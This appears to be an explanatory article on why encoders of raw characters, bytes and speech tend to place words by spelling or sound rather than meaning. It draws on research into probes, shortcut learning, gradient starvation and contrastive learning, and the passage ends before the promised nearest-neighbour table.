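# Why encoders of raw text and speech may capture spelling and sound instead of meaning

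## What does it mean for an encoder to capture form and not meaning?

An encoder is the part of a machine-learning model that turns an input, such as a written word or a stretch of speech, into one or more vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, typically a few hundred long. These vectors are the encoder's representation of the input. The rest of the model works only from this representation, so it will tend to treat two inputs alike if their representations are nearly the same.

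Two words can be similar in surface form (spelling and sound), like "accept" and "except", or in lexical meaning, like "big" and "large". An encoder captures form and not meaning when its vectors for "accept" and "except" lie close together and its vectors for "big" and "large" do not. This is common in encoders that take in raw characters or raw audio, and it matters because people mostly want such encoders for tasks that depend on what words mean, such as search or translation.

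### From an input to a vector

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors u and v it equals their dot product (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

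An encoder's output depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, which most encoders get in two stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on a large body of text or audio with a task that needs no human labels, such as predicting hidden words. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of examples of the job they want done, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. Both stages adjust the weights to reduce the model's errors, and the position of the vector for "dog" is a by-product of those adjustments that no one specifies.

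Most language models take in text as tokens rather than letters. A tokenizer cuts the text into words or subword tokens, which are frequent strings of characters that the model treats as single units, and gives each token a number. The model uses that number to look up a vector in a table with one learned row per token. The rows start out random, so before training, the vectors for "cat" and "cats" have no more in common than those for "cat" and "parliament". Any likeness they gain later comes from the way the two tokens occur in text. *Hierarchical Character Embeddings* (Nguyen, Ngo and Chen, 2019) left lookup vectors out of a test on predicting the pronunciation of Chinese characters because a model with a separate row for every character cannot learn that two characters share a part.

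A character encoder has a much smaller table, with one row per letter, and builds a word's vector from its sequence of letters. A byte encoder does the same with bytes, the units in which computers store text. There are 256 possible bytes. A plain English letter takes up one, and most Chinese characters take up three. Some designs combine token rows with spelling. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the model averages each token's own row with a vector computed from the first 16 bytes of the token's spelling, so the vectors for "cat" and "cats" overlap from the first step of training.

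A speech encoder starts from a waveform rather than letters. The waveform is a record of air pressure, often with 16,000 readings a second. At that rate, half a second of someone saying "dog" comes to 8,000 numbers. Many systems first convert the waveform into spectral features, which give the energy at different frequencies in each short slice of time. *Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi, 2020) examined three speech models. One took in 80 such numbers per slice plus three for pitch, and the other two took in 39 numbers per slice in a more compressed format. Nothing in this input marks where a word begins. Two recordings of "dog" by different speakers may well differ more, number for number, than "dog" and "dig" from the same speaker.

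### Why form is a poor guide to meaning

The word for "dog" is *chien* in French and *perro* in Spanish. Linguists, following Ferdinand de Saussure, call this the arbitrariness of the sign, because nothing in the sound of a word fits it to the thing it stands for. People have to remember what a word means. They can learn very little about an unfamiliar word from other words it happens to resemble, and the same is true of an encoder that has to represent a rare word based on its spelling.

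Pimentel, McCarthy and colleagues (2019), in *Meaning to Form*, put a number on this. They trained a network to predict the sounds of a word one after another and measured its average uncertainty, or entropy, in bits per sound. They then trained a network on the same task but started it off with a vector for the word's meaning, built from the contexts in which people use the word and without any information about its spelling. If meaning gives a clue to form, the uncertainty drops. Their measure is the drop as a share of the original uncertainty:

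U = (H(form) − H(form given meaning)) / H(form)

For English, the entropy was 3.401 bits per sound and the drop was 0.110 bits, so U was about 3.2%. U was 4.8% for Dutch and 5.3% for German. Across 106 languages, for which Pimentel and colleagues had lists of about a thousand basic concepts, U averaged 1.37%.

Even that small figure partly reflects grammar. In many languages verbs share an ending, so a meaning vector that marks a word as a verb also helps predict its last sounds. Once Pimentel and colleagues controlled for grammatical class, the average over the 106 languages fell to 0.2%, and the number of languages with a statistically significant effect fell from 87 to 17. These averages are probably too low, since the word lists were short and the meaning vectors came from English for every language. With the same control, the figures for the larger English, Dutch and German vocabularies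 were 2.5%, 2.8% and 4.8%. Even in German, meaning left about 95% of the information in a word's form unexplained.

*Wordform Similarity Increases With Semantic Similarity* (Dautriche, Mahowald and colleagues, 2016) comes closer to an encoder's situation because it compares pairs of words. It uses the 5,000 most frequent words in the Wikipedias of 100 languages. For each pair of equal length, the researchers computed the edit distance, which is the number of single-letter changes that turn one word into the other, and a distance in meaning based on how often the two words occur in the same articles. To estimate the effect of chance, they reshuffled the meanings among words of the same length 10,000 times. For four-letter words, the correlation between the two distances was positive in every language and beyond chance in 94 of them, but it averaged only 0.040, which accounts for less than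 0.2% of the variation.

Still, words with similar spellings do tend to have similar meanings. Pairs that differ in one letter, like "cat" and "car", were on average 3.5 times as common among the tenth of pairs closest in meaning as among the tenth furthest apart. So an encoder that placed words by spelling would do only a little better than chance at placing them by meaning.

Languages arguably benefit from this loose link between form and meaning. Words with related meanings tend to appear in the same contexts, so a listener who half hears a weather forecast needs "sun" and "wind" to sound different. In 1668 John Wilkins published a design for a language in which a word's form would encode its category, as if all plant names began with g and all animal names with z. Words with related meanings would then sound alike as well as appear in the same contexts, which would make them the easiest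 to confuse.

### Where form does carry meaning

The biggest exception is morphology, the building of words from stems and affixes. "Walk" and "walking" share a stem and most of their meaning, and so do "brave" and "bravely". But some words only look related in this way, such as "ginger" and "gingerly", an example from Dautriche and colleagues. An encoder also can't easily tell from the amount of overlap whether two words share meaning, because edit distance can put a misleading pair closer together than a related one. "Walking" is three letters away from "walk", or 0.43 after dividing by the length of the longer word, while "except" is only two letters away from "accept", or 0.33.

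*A Joint Model for Word Embedding and Word Morphology* (Cao and Rei, 2016) shows where spelling helps an encoder represent meaning and where it doesn't. It compares a character encoder, trained to predict the words that occur around each word, with lookup vectors trained on the same text. The encoder's vector for the misspelling "definately", which was absent from the training vocabulary, was closest to the vector for "definitely", whereas a lookup table has no vector for an unseen word. On analogies like "amazing is to amazingly as apparent is to what?", where meaning and spelling change together, the encoder got 52.5% right and the lookup vectors 51.3%. On analogies about capitals, currencies and the like, where spelling is no help, the encoder got 2.5% right and the lookup vectors 33.9%.

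Some sound patterns smaller than stems and affixes are loosely associated with a meaning, and linguists call them phonesthemes. The standard English example is gl-, which begins several words about light, such as "gleam", "glitter" and "glow". Pimentel and colleagues looked for these patterns by testing whether meaning predicted a given opening or ending better than it did in random sets of words. Their method identified gl-, sl- ("slop", "slush"), sn- ("sneak", "snout") and the ending -mp ("stump", "lump"). Such patterns cover only small parts of the vocabulary and have exceptions, such as "glue" and "glove", which aren't about light.

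Chinese writing builds hints about meaning into the form of its characters. More than 80% of modern characters combine a part that hints at the meaning with a part that hints at the pronunciation, according to *Reading-Related Skills Associated With Acquisition of Chinese as a Second/Foreign Language* (Chen and Zhao, 2022). For example, the character for "eat" (吃) contains the one for "mouth" (口). Among characters taught in elementary school, the meaning part is directly relevant in about 58% and indirectly relevant in 30%. In 9% it is no help, as in the character for "brief" (略), which contains the one for "field" (田).

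Nguyen and colleagues found at most a small benefit from letting a model use these parts. They built character vectors from the parts and tested them in a language model, which predicts the next character. They scored it by perplexity, which measures the model's uncertainty, so lower is better. Perplexity fell from 19.14 with ordinary lookup vectors to 18.71 on one collection of text, and from 55.42 to 53.96 on another. On two of the five collections, the basic version of their method did slightly worse than lookup. It seems that a model given plenty of text can learn from context most of the information the parts would provide.

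### Three words and two arrangements

Changing one letter turns "dog" into "dig", so their edit distance is 1. "Puppy" shares no letters with either word, so turning either one into "puppy" takes three substitutions and two insertions, an edit distance of 5. Because long words have more room to differ, researchers often divide the distance by the length of the longer word, which gives 1/3 for "dog" and "dig" and 5/5 for the other two pairs. The calculation works the same way on strings of speech sounds, where "dog" and "dig" differ in one sound out of three.

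Now suppose that an encoder gives each word a vector of just two numbers. In an arrangement ordered by form, the vectors might be

dog = (4, 3), dig = (3, 4), puppy = (−3, 4)

and in an arrangement ordered by meaning they might be

dog = (4, 3), puppy = (3, 4), dig = (−3, 4)

All these vectors have length 5, so each cosine similarity is the dot product divided by 25. For "dog" and "dig" in the form-ordered set, the similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96.

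| Pair | Edit distance | Divided by longer length | Cosine, ordered by form | Cosine, ordered by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, dig | 1 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| dog, puppy | 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| dig, puppy | 5 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The two sets contain the same three vectors and differ only in which vector is assigned to which word. Real encoders fall somewhere between these extremes. Shortcuts are features that a model relies on because they are easy to extract, and the theory of shortcuts is meant to explain why trained encoders so often arrange words mostly by form.

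### How to tell the arrangements apart

Researchers can't inspect thousands of words in hundreds of dimensions by eye, so they need a summary. Raw cosine similarity is misleading because the vectors in many trained encoders all point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated words score high. Researchers can correct for this by comparing matched pairs with random ones. Suppose that near-homophones, words like "dog" and "dig" whose sounds differ little, average 0.85, synonyms average 0.81, and random pairs average 0.80. Similar sound then adds 0.05 to the score and similar meaning adds 0.01, so almost all of the synonyms' 0.81 comes from the direction that all the vectors share. Subtracting the random average also guards against being misled by collapse, in which an encoder gives nearly the same vector to every input, because every pair would then score close to 1 and every difference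 would be close to 0. Choi and colleagues (2024) compared speech models in this way.

Comparing "brave" with "courageous" will distinguish an encoder of meaning from an encoder of form, because the words are close in meaning but spelled differently, so only the encoder of meaning would put them together. "Brave" and "bravely" are useless for this test because either encoder would put them together.

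Another approach computes a correlation across all pairs. Chrupała and colleagues define the similarity of two strings as 1 minus the edit distance divided by the longer length, and correlate it with the cosine similarity of the vectors. For the three invented pairs above, the correlation is 0.96 in the form-ordered set and −0.73 in the meaning-ordered one. Human similarity ratings can also be used in place of string similarity. Cao and Rei used WordSim353, a set of 353 word pairs rated by people. The correlation with these ratings was 0.667 for lookup vectors and 0.345 for their character encoder.

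The character encoder's nearest neighbours for "germany" began with "germaine", "germanies" and "germain". When Cao and Rei restricted the list to words that occur at least 100 times in the text, it became "poland", "german", "spain", "germans" and "france". The same encoder seemed to capture form or meaning depending on how common the listed words were, which is a good reason to check the frequency of the test words before drawing conclusions from a single score.

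A correlation with form should also be compared with the correlation that an untrained network produces. Chrupała and colleagues ran their tests on networks whose weights were still at their random starting values. Most of the scores were well above zero, and some were close to those of trained networks. An encoder with random weights can preserve some of the similarity already in its input, so part of what looks like a learned sensitivity to sound may have required no learning. Such an encoder mostly can't preserve similarity of meaning, because the input hardly contains it.

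### What a probe can read and what distances show

The remaining tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on fixed representations to test what they contain. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, gave a probe the lookup vector of a token and had it predict whether the token contains a certain letter. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, repeated the test with a correction for length, because long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter. With the vectors of GPT-J, an openly available language model, their probe was right 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. (The higher accuracies in Kaushal and Mahowald's headline results, they point out, hold only for the letter z.)

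This result is surprising because a lookup table contains no letters. To find where the information comes from, Sato and Sasano trained small models of their own. With whole words as tokens, the probe reached 61.2% accuracy. They then replaced each word in the training text with its own fixed random string, which preserves the grammar and sense of each sentence but breaks the link between spelling and use, and accuracy fell to exactly 50%. The probe had been able to detect letters because the link between a word's spelling and its use is not entirely arbitrary. English adverbs, for example, tend to behave alike and to end in -ly, so a vector that places a word among the adverbs is also evidence that the word contains a y. Subword tokens add further clues, because a tokenizer's rules for splitting words affect which tokens follow which.

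A probe can recover some spelling from an encoder's vectors even if they are arranged largely by use, so a successful probe does not show that the encoder is form-based. The complexity of the probe needed is also informative. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, could predict the first letter of a token from its lookup vector with over 80% accuracy in three of four language models, and later letters less accurately. They needed a probe with several layers to do it. A linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the vector's entries, failed to extract the letters.

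A representation can also contain meaning while its distances follow form. An experiment on artificial data shows the mechanism more clearly than any experiment on words. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) first reported it, and Lampinen, Chan and colleagues returned to it in *Representation biases* (2025). The researchers trained a small network to output two unrelated properties of its input. The easy property could be determined from a weighted sum of the input, while the hard one required a complicated combination of entries. The network learned to output both without error on new inputs. Yet in its last layer before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance (the spread of the vectors), and the hard one for about 5%.

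Cosine similarity and correlations between sets of distances mostly reflect whichever property spreads the vectors out most. This network did both jobs perfectly, but its distances resembled those of a network trained on the easy property alone and were very different from those of one trained on the hard property alone. If spelling is the easy property and meaning the hard one, an encoder could look form-based by every distance measure and still contain the information a later layer needs to tell "dog" from "dig". A search engine that ranked results by the cosine similarity of those vectors would return words that look alike, even though a classifier trained on the same vectors might easily sort words by meaning.

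## Why does training favour surface features?

Training adjusts an encoder's weights to reduce its errors, and stops adjusting them once the errors are gone. If the encoder can remove most of its errors using spelling alone, few remain to push it towards meaning. Even where meaning would remove more errors, the encoder may rely on spelling because it is easier to extract from a string of letters.

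Suppose a developer trains a character encoder to pick out adverbs. Most adverbs in the training set end in -ly, and few other words do. The encoder can do well by checking the last two letters, though it will then get "family" and "soon" wrong. Learning how people use each word would avoid those mistakes, but usage is much harder to work out from letters, so the encoder relies too much on the -ly ending.

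### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, the answer the model should give. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. If only predictivity mattered, a well-trained model would rely on each feature exactly as much as the statistics of the data justify. Hermann and colleagues measured how far real models depart from that.

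They made artificial data in which they could set the two properties separately. Each example has a label y, which is −1 or +1, and two hidden numbers: a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s. Both numbers come from bell curves with a spread of 1, whose centres depend on the label:

z_c ~ N(y μ_c, 1) and z_s ~ N(y μ_s, 1)

The best way to guess the label from a single feature is to use the feature's sign, and this guess is right more often when the centre, μ, is further from zero. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and a μ of 1.04 gives 0.85. The core feature always had a predictivity of 0.9, and the two features had a correlation of 0.6 among examples with the same label.

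The model gets the features only in mixed form, as a list of 100 numbers:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1, and each α is an amplification factor. Raising α_s makes the shortcut feature take up more of the input without making it more informative, much as a background can fill most of a photograph. The second way to change availability is nesting, in which the researchers pass a feature through one or more layers of a random network before adding it to the input. The model then has to undo those layers to recover the feature.

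A model can reasonably rely on the shortcut feature to some extent, since that feature contains a little information that the core feature lacks. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each model with the best possible classifier for the same data. When the shortcut feature has a predictivity of 0.85, that classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. It is right 90.7% of the time, hardly more often than a classifier that uses the core feature alone.

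To score a model, the researchers gave it 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two features. They measured how closely the model's decisions followed the shortcut feature and subtracted how closely those decisions followed the core feature. The shortcut bias is the model's score minus the best classifier's score. Zero means the model relies on the shortcut feature as much as it should, and a positive value means it relies on that feature too much.

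The standard model in these experiments had eight layers of 128 units and learned from 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the model relied more on the amplified one. When the researchers amplified the shortcut feature 64 times as much as the core feature, it relied more on the shortcut even though the shortcut's predictivity was only 0.85. One trained model that they plotted had a shortcut bias of 0.53.

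The shortcut bias grew with the number of layers. It also depended on nonlinearity, meaning that a network's units do more than compute weighted sums. The most common nonlinear unit, the ReLU, computes a weighted sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative. Networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs had a clear shortcut bias, while networks with one hidden layer of linear units had almost none. As expected, when two features had the same amplitude, models also relied too much on the less deeply nested one.

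The same thing happens with images. Hermann and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures of a circle and a square, in which each feature's value set the colour of one shape. The classifier relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable guide. On photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, classifiers relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. The classifiers were more accurate when the researchers enlarged the birds or removed parts of the background or its colour.

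### A worked example

The simplest case needs only two features and a linear model. Suppose that both features always match the label, but one has amplitude 4 and the other has amplitude 1. An example with label y then has the input (4y, y), and the model's output is

f = w₁ · 4y + w₂ · y

Training starts with both weights at zero and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error. With squared error, the change in a weight is the learning rate η times the remaining error times the input on that weight. Writing e for the remaining error, 1 − (4w₁ + w₂), each step is

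change in w₁ = η · e · 4
change in w₂ = η · e · 1

So w₁ is always four times w₂. The strong feature contributes 4w₁ to the output, because the model multiplies the weight by the amplitude again, so its contribution is 16 times the weak feature's. Learning stops when the contributions add up to 1, at w₁ = 4/17 and w₂ = 1/17. The strong feature then provides 16/17 of the output.

Both features predicted the label perfectly, so the unequal split comes entirely from availability. Further training won't change it, because there is no error left. If the strong feature has the wrong sign in a later input, the model's output will be −16/17 + 1/17 = −15/17 of the correct value, and its answer will be wrong.

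Linear models avoid this outcome if the features are only partly correlated. Suppose the strong feature matches the label in 85% of examples, while the weak one still matches in all of them. In the other 15%, relying on the strong feature produces an error that only the weak feature can remove, so learning continues. The table shows the contributions in both cases with a learning rate of 0.01.

| Steps | Both always right: strong | Both always right: weak | Strong right 85% of the time: strong | Strong right 85% of the time: weak |
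|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.99 |

In the second case, the model at first relies on the strong feature but gradually stops. Only one pair of weights gives the lowest possible error, and gradient descent eventually reaches it. Amplifying a feature can't change which solution is best, because a linear model can cancel a fourfold increase in the feature by using a weight a quarter of the size. But when the features are perfectly correlated, every pair of weights with 4w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits the data, and which pair training reaches depends on amplitude.

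A nonlinear network can usually fit its training data in many different ways, which probably makes it more like the perfectly correlated case. Hermann and colleagues proved a result in this direction for very wide networks with one hidden layer. With linear units, the network's predictions are equally sensitive to both features however much one of them is amplified. With ReLUs, the difference in sensitivity has the same sign as

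a₁² μ₁² − a₂² μ₂²

where a is a feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its centre from zero. Availability and predictivity thus trade off against each other directly. By this formula, a feature with a predictivity of 0.85 needs only about 1.24 times the amplification of one with 0.9 to have more influence. But the proof relies on several approximations, and the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of their measure, so the formula tells us more about the direction of the bias than about its size.

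### Gradient starvation

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability. Under this loss, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the right answer. For a two-way choice, this difference is 0.5 at the start of training. Once an easy feature has raised the probability to 0.99, the difference is 0.01, a fiftieth of its original value, so any harder feature in the same example now has very little effect on the weights.

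*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described it for features that differ in frequency, where learning the common ones slows down the learning of the rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) gave a general definition, under which one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained model's response to the second. The paper proved that, in very wide networks that choose between two classes, this happens whenever two features differ in strength and the training data couples them slightly.

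In their simplest demonstration, the two classes formed interlocking curves of points, and a network learned a curved boundary between them. The researchers then moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate the classes. The network now used only the horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods for preventing overfitting all failed to bring back the curved boundary.

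Their best-known test uses coloured images of handwritten digits. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, and the colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. An ordinary network got 23.7% of the test images right, compared with 73.0% for one trained on grey images. This is weaker evidence about availability than it looks, because the researchers deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the shape of the digit predicted the label at most 75% of the time. Colour was more predictive during training, so even an ideal learner would have relied on it.

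A test on photographs of celebrities avoids this problem. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, so the hair is the best guide, but very few of the blond people in the photographs are men. The network was right 94.6% of the time overall but only 40.4% of the time on blond men. Pezeshki and colleagues then added a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming very confident on the basis of one feature. Accuracy on blond men rose to 83.2% and overall accuracy fell to 91.6%, which shows that the training data already contained the information the network needed.

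*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extreme case of starvation from earlier work by Shah and colleagues. Each input joined a picture of a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to determine the label. The trained networks used only the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. Larger networks also used only the digit.

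In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved something similar for a feature that a network can learn only by combining inputs. In their data every input is +1 or −1, and the label depends on whether the first two are equal, so neither helps alone. A third input matches the label in most examples. The network's weight on this third input grows exponentially at first. The network then classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, so they influence training less, and it hardly learns to compare the first two inputs.

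As the number of inputs grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third input matches the label and 0% on the rest. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the comparison if the third input were uninformative. The proof only covers cases where the share of mismatched examples shrinks towards zero. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when this share stays constant, the network eventually learns the comparison too but keeps the shortcut.

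### Feature suppression without labels

Developers often train encoders without labels, so the account so far covers only part of the problem. Contrastive learning is one common method. The developer makes two altered versions of each input, such as two random crops of a photograph, and trains the encoder to give them similar vectors while giving different vectors to other inputs in the same batch. For an input x and its partner x⁺, the loss is

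L = −log [ exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(x, x′)/τ) ]

where s is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, the sum runs over the partner and all the other inputs, and τ is a setting called the temperature. Any feature that the two versions share and that differs between inputs will reduce this loss, whether or not anyone cares about it.

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, tested this by attaching a random number to each image. They wrote the number in binary, as extra channels alongside the red, green and blue ones, and kept it the same in both versions of the image. On a set of small photographs, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the picture completely.

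This happens because contrastive learning only requires the encoder to tell apart the images in one batch. Ten bits can provide 1,024 different numbers, roughly enough to identify every image in a batch of that size. After that, using the picture can hardly reduce the loss any further. Larger batches help very little, because every extra bit doubles the batch size needed. At 30 bits, the batch would have to contain more than a billion images. The random numbers did much less damage to a model trained to rebuild its input.

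Chen and colleagues found the same effect with features visible in the picture. They placed two handwritten digits on one canvas and made one larger. When the digits were the same size, a classifier trained on the encoder's vectors identified either with 98.7% accuracy. When one was four times as wide and tall as the other, accuracy on the small digit fell to 20.3%, close to the 16.5% for an untrained network. With an encoder trained on labels, accuracy on the small digit was still 99.0%.

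Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) showed in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that better optimisation would not solve this. They say an encoder suppresses a feature if changing that feature makes no difference to the distribution of its vectors, and distinguishes a feature if inputs with different values of it never get the same vector. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that for any feature, some encoder that suppresses it and some encoder that distinguishes it both reach the lowest possible loss. A developer therefore can't tell from the loss whether the encoder has learned the feature that matters.

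Robinson and colleagues also trained 33 encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss represented colour better, but shape and texture worse. When they made the other inputs in the comparison harder to tell apart from x, the encoders learned more about shape and texture and less about colour. They explain this with a second proof that if all the inputs in a comparison share a feature, an encoder must suppress that feature to reach the lowest loss. They avoided the trade-off by adjusting the vectors during training to make the features already in use less helpful, which improved the representation of colour, shape and texture.

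### Formal definitions of a shortcut

Researchers agree on most examples of shortcuts but define them differently. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core feature and a spurious feature, and defines shortcut learning as relying on the spurious one. During training, the spurious feature gives information about the label that the core feature lacks, but it no longer does so once the model is in use.

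This narrow definition excludes both the coloured digits and the adverbs. Colour still gives information about the label in the test images, because it matches the label so rarely that a model could do well by predicting labels that don't match the colour. If a word's use fully determines whether it is an adverb, the -ly ending adds no information even during training, so it doesn't count as spurious. Hermann and colleagues' definition is more useful for encoders of words because it depends only on whether a model relies on an available feature more than the best classifier would.

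Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, define a shortcut by comparing pairs of inputs. Take all the pairs that differ in feature A but share feature B. Their score for A is the share of these pairs to which the model gives the same answer, minus the share that really have the same label:

S_A = P(same answer) − P(same label)

They compute S_B the same way from pairs that differ in B and share A. Feature A is a shortcut relative to B if S_A is less than S_B, and the size of the bias is (S_B − S_A)/2.

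This also applies to words. Let A be spelling and B be meaning, and suppose the task is to sort words by meaning. "Big" and "large" are spelled differently but should get the same answer, while "accept" and "except" are spelled almost the same but should get different answers. A model that sorted words purely by spelling would get both kinds of pair wrong. S_A would be 0 − 1 = −1 and S_B would be 1 − 0 = 1, giving the maximum bias of 1.

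However, the definition may be too broad. Li and colleagues prove that any model with accuracy between 0 and 100% has some shortcut if a perfectly reliable core feature exists. Their definition doesn't require a shortcut to be easy to learn, so even an arbitrary pattern in a model's mistakes could qualify.

### Does the bias depend on how the model is trained?

Li and colleagues also use game theory to study when a network abandons a shortcut. They treat each training example as a player with two strategies, pushing the weights towards detecting the core feature or towards detecting the shortcut. The payoff is the drop in that example's error. Over time, more examples adopt whichever strategy has the higher payoff, with occasional random switches.

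If every update uses the whole training set, all the examples end up pushing the network towards the shortcut, but with small random batches they can all come to push towards the core feature. This is because the mix of strategies varies from batch to batch, and the core strategy does well in batches where many examples happen to follow it. Small batches help only while the core strategy has the greater potential benefit, and Li and colleagues note that a network that has learned too much of the shortcut may be unable to recover.

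The model assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two features and that each example has exactly two strategies of equal strength. The experimental support is modest. On coloured digits, where colour accounted for more of the variation between images than the digit did, test accuracy was 98.06% after training with batches of 128 and 97.10% after training on the full set. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network also learned from random batches, but the shortcut still dominated. The two results don't contradict each other, because LaBonte and Muthukumar used large batches and a shortcut that was almost perfectly reliable, but they do show that random batches don't reliably prevent a network from depending on a shortcut.

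More data may help encoders learn meaning in some cases. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to sending the training labels as a compressed message that describes a rule and then corrects its mistakes. Suppose a spelling rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves corrections of 0.5 bits per word, while a meaning rule takes 10,000 bits and leaves 0.1 bits per word. The meaning rule gives the shorter message only when there are more than 24,750 words. Marty and colleagues found that neural networks switched features in the order this account predicts. But no amount of data favours the complex rule if the simple one makes equally few mistakes.

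The optimiser also affects which patterns a network learns. Ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the data first, and *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) finds the same in a simplified version of attention, the mechanism that language models use to combine words. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) argues that Muon, a newer optimiser, learns strong and weak patterns more evenly, although it may also rely more on spurious features. *Position* (2026) suggests that networks may favour frequent patterns, which tend to be simple in natural data, rather than simplicity itself.

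### From images to letters and sounds

None of these experiments tested whether an encoder relies on a word's spelling or sound instead of its meaning. Their results plausibly apply to that question, but this is an inference.

Letters are highly available to a character encoder. Its first layer has a vector for each letter, so a weighted sum is enough to detect a "d" in a word. A speech encoder gets the energy at each frequency directly if its input is spectral features, and can compute it in its early layers if its input is a waveform. The meaning of "dog" is much less available. No single letter indicates an animal, and changing one letter gives the unrelated word "dig", so the encoder has to respond to particular letters in a particular order. Similarly, in LaBonte and Muthukumar's comparison of two inputs, neither input was any help alone. The encoder also has to use the surrounding words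 to work out which meaning of a word like "bat" is intended, which takes further layers.

Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on two equally predictive features usually relied on the one that was easier to read from the network before training. In speech networks, sound may have this advantage over meaning, because Chrupała and colleagues' untrained networks already gave similar vectors to similar-sounding inputs. These findings suggest that a speech encoder will rely on sound wherever sound and meaning are equally useful for its task.

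How useful spelling is depends on the task. If an encoder has to predict the next letter, spelling is a large part of what it needs to know, so relying on it isn't a shortcut. In contrastive learning, the encoder can match two versions of a word by their spelling, without learning anything about what the word means, unless the two versions are spelled differently. This works because almost every word has its own spelling, which can identify it as the random numbers did in Chen and colleagues' experiment. If the task is to predict the surrounding words, spelling is a poor guide apart from stems and endings, and a bias towards it would be harmful.

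Cao and Rei's comparison comes closest to testing this last case. Their lookup vectors, which had no access to spelling, did far better than their character encoder on analogies about capitals and currencies. The availability account predicts this result, but shared weights could also explain it. Training can change one word's lookup vector without affecting any other word's, whereas a character encoder uses the same weights for every word and may struggle to separate "dog" from "dig" for that reason alone.

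A more direct test would be to train a character encoder to predict surrounding words in text where each word is replaced by a fixed random string, as in Sato and Sasano's. The encoder could read spelling just as easily, but spelling would give no clues to meaning or grammar. If the encoder still gave similar vectors to similar strings, such clues could not be the cause.

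## Do character and byte encoders group words by spelling?

The first vector that a character or byte encoder builds for a word mostly reflects its spelling. Later layers can bring words with related meanings together, though how far they do so seems to depend on the training task. One of the oldest and clearest demonstrations is in *Character-Aware Neural Language Models* (Kim, Jernite and colleagues, 2016), which presents a language model that reads each word as a string of letters and predicts the next word. The paper lists the nearest neighbours of several words at two depths in the network.

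### From letters to a word vector

In this model each letter has a learned vector of 15 numbers. A filter is a set of weights that covers a few neighbouring letters at a time, from one to seven in the larger version of the model. The model slides the filter along the word. At each position i it multiplies the filter's weights H by the matching entries of the letter vectors C, adds up the results and a constant b, and squashes the total to a value between −1 and 1:

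f[i] = tanh(⟨C[i to i+w−1], H⟩ + b)

where w is the filter's width. It keeps only the highest of these values, y = max f[i], which measures how well the best-matching part of the word fits the filter. The larger version has 1,100 filters, so its vector for a word has 1,100 entries.

Words that share letters get similar vectors almost automatically. A three-letter filter that responds most strongly to "you" gives the same value for "you", "your", "young" and "youth". Random filters also give the same value for the same letters, so some of this similarity exists before training.

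The vector y then passes through one or two highway layers, which compute

z = t ⊙ g(W_H y + b_H) + (1 − t) ⊙ y, with t = σ(W_T y + b_T)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, g is a ReLU, and σ squashes each number to between 0 and 1. The first term of z is a new combination of all the entries of y, and the second term is y itself. The gate t sets the proportions separately for each entry. Kim and colleagues started b_T at about −2, which puts t near 0.12, so at first the layer passes on about 88% of each entry unchanged. Training can raise t for the entries where a new combination helps predict the next word.

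The table gives the nearest neighbours of four words before and after the highway layers, alongside their neighbours in a model of similar size that looks up a vector for each word. Both models learned from about a million words of newspaper text.

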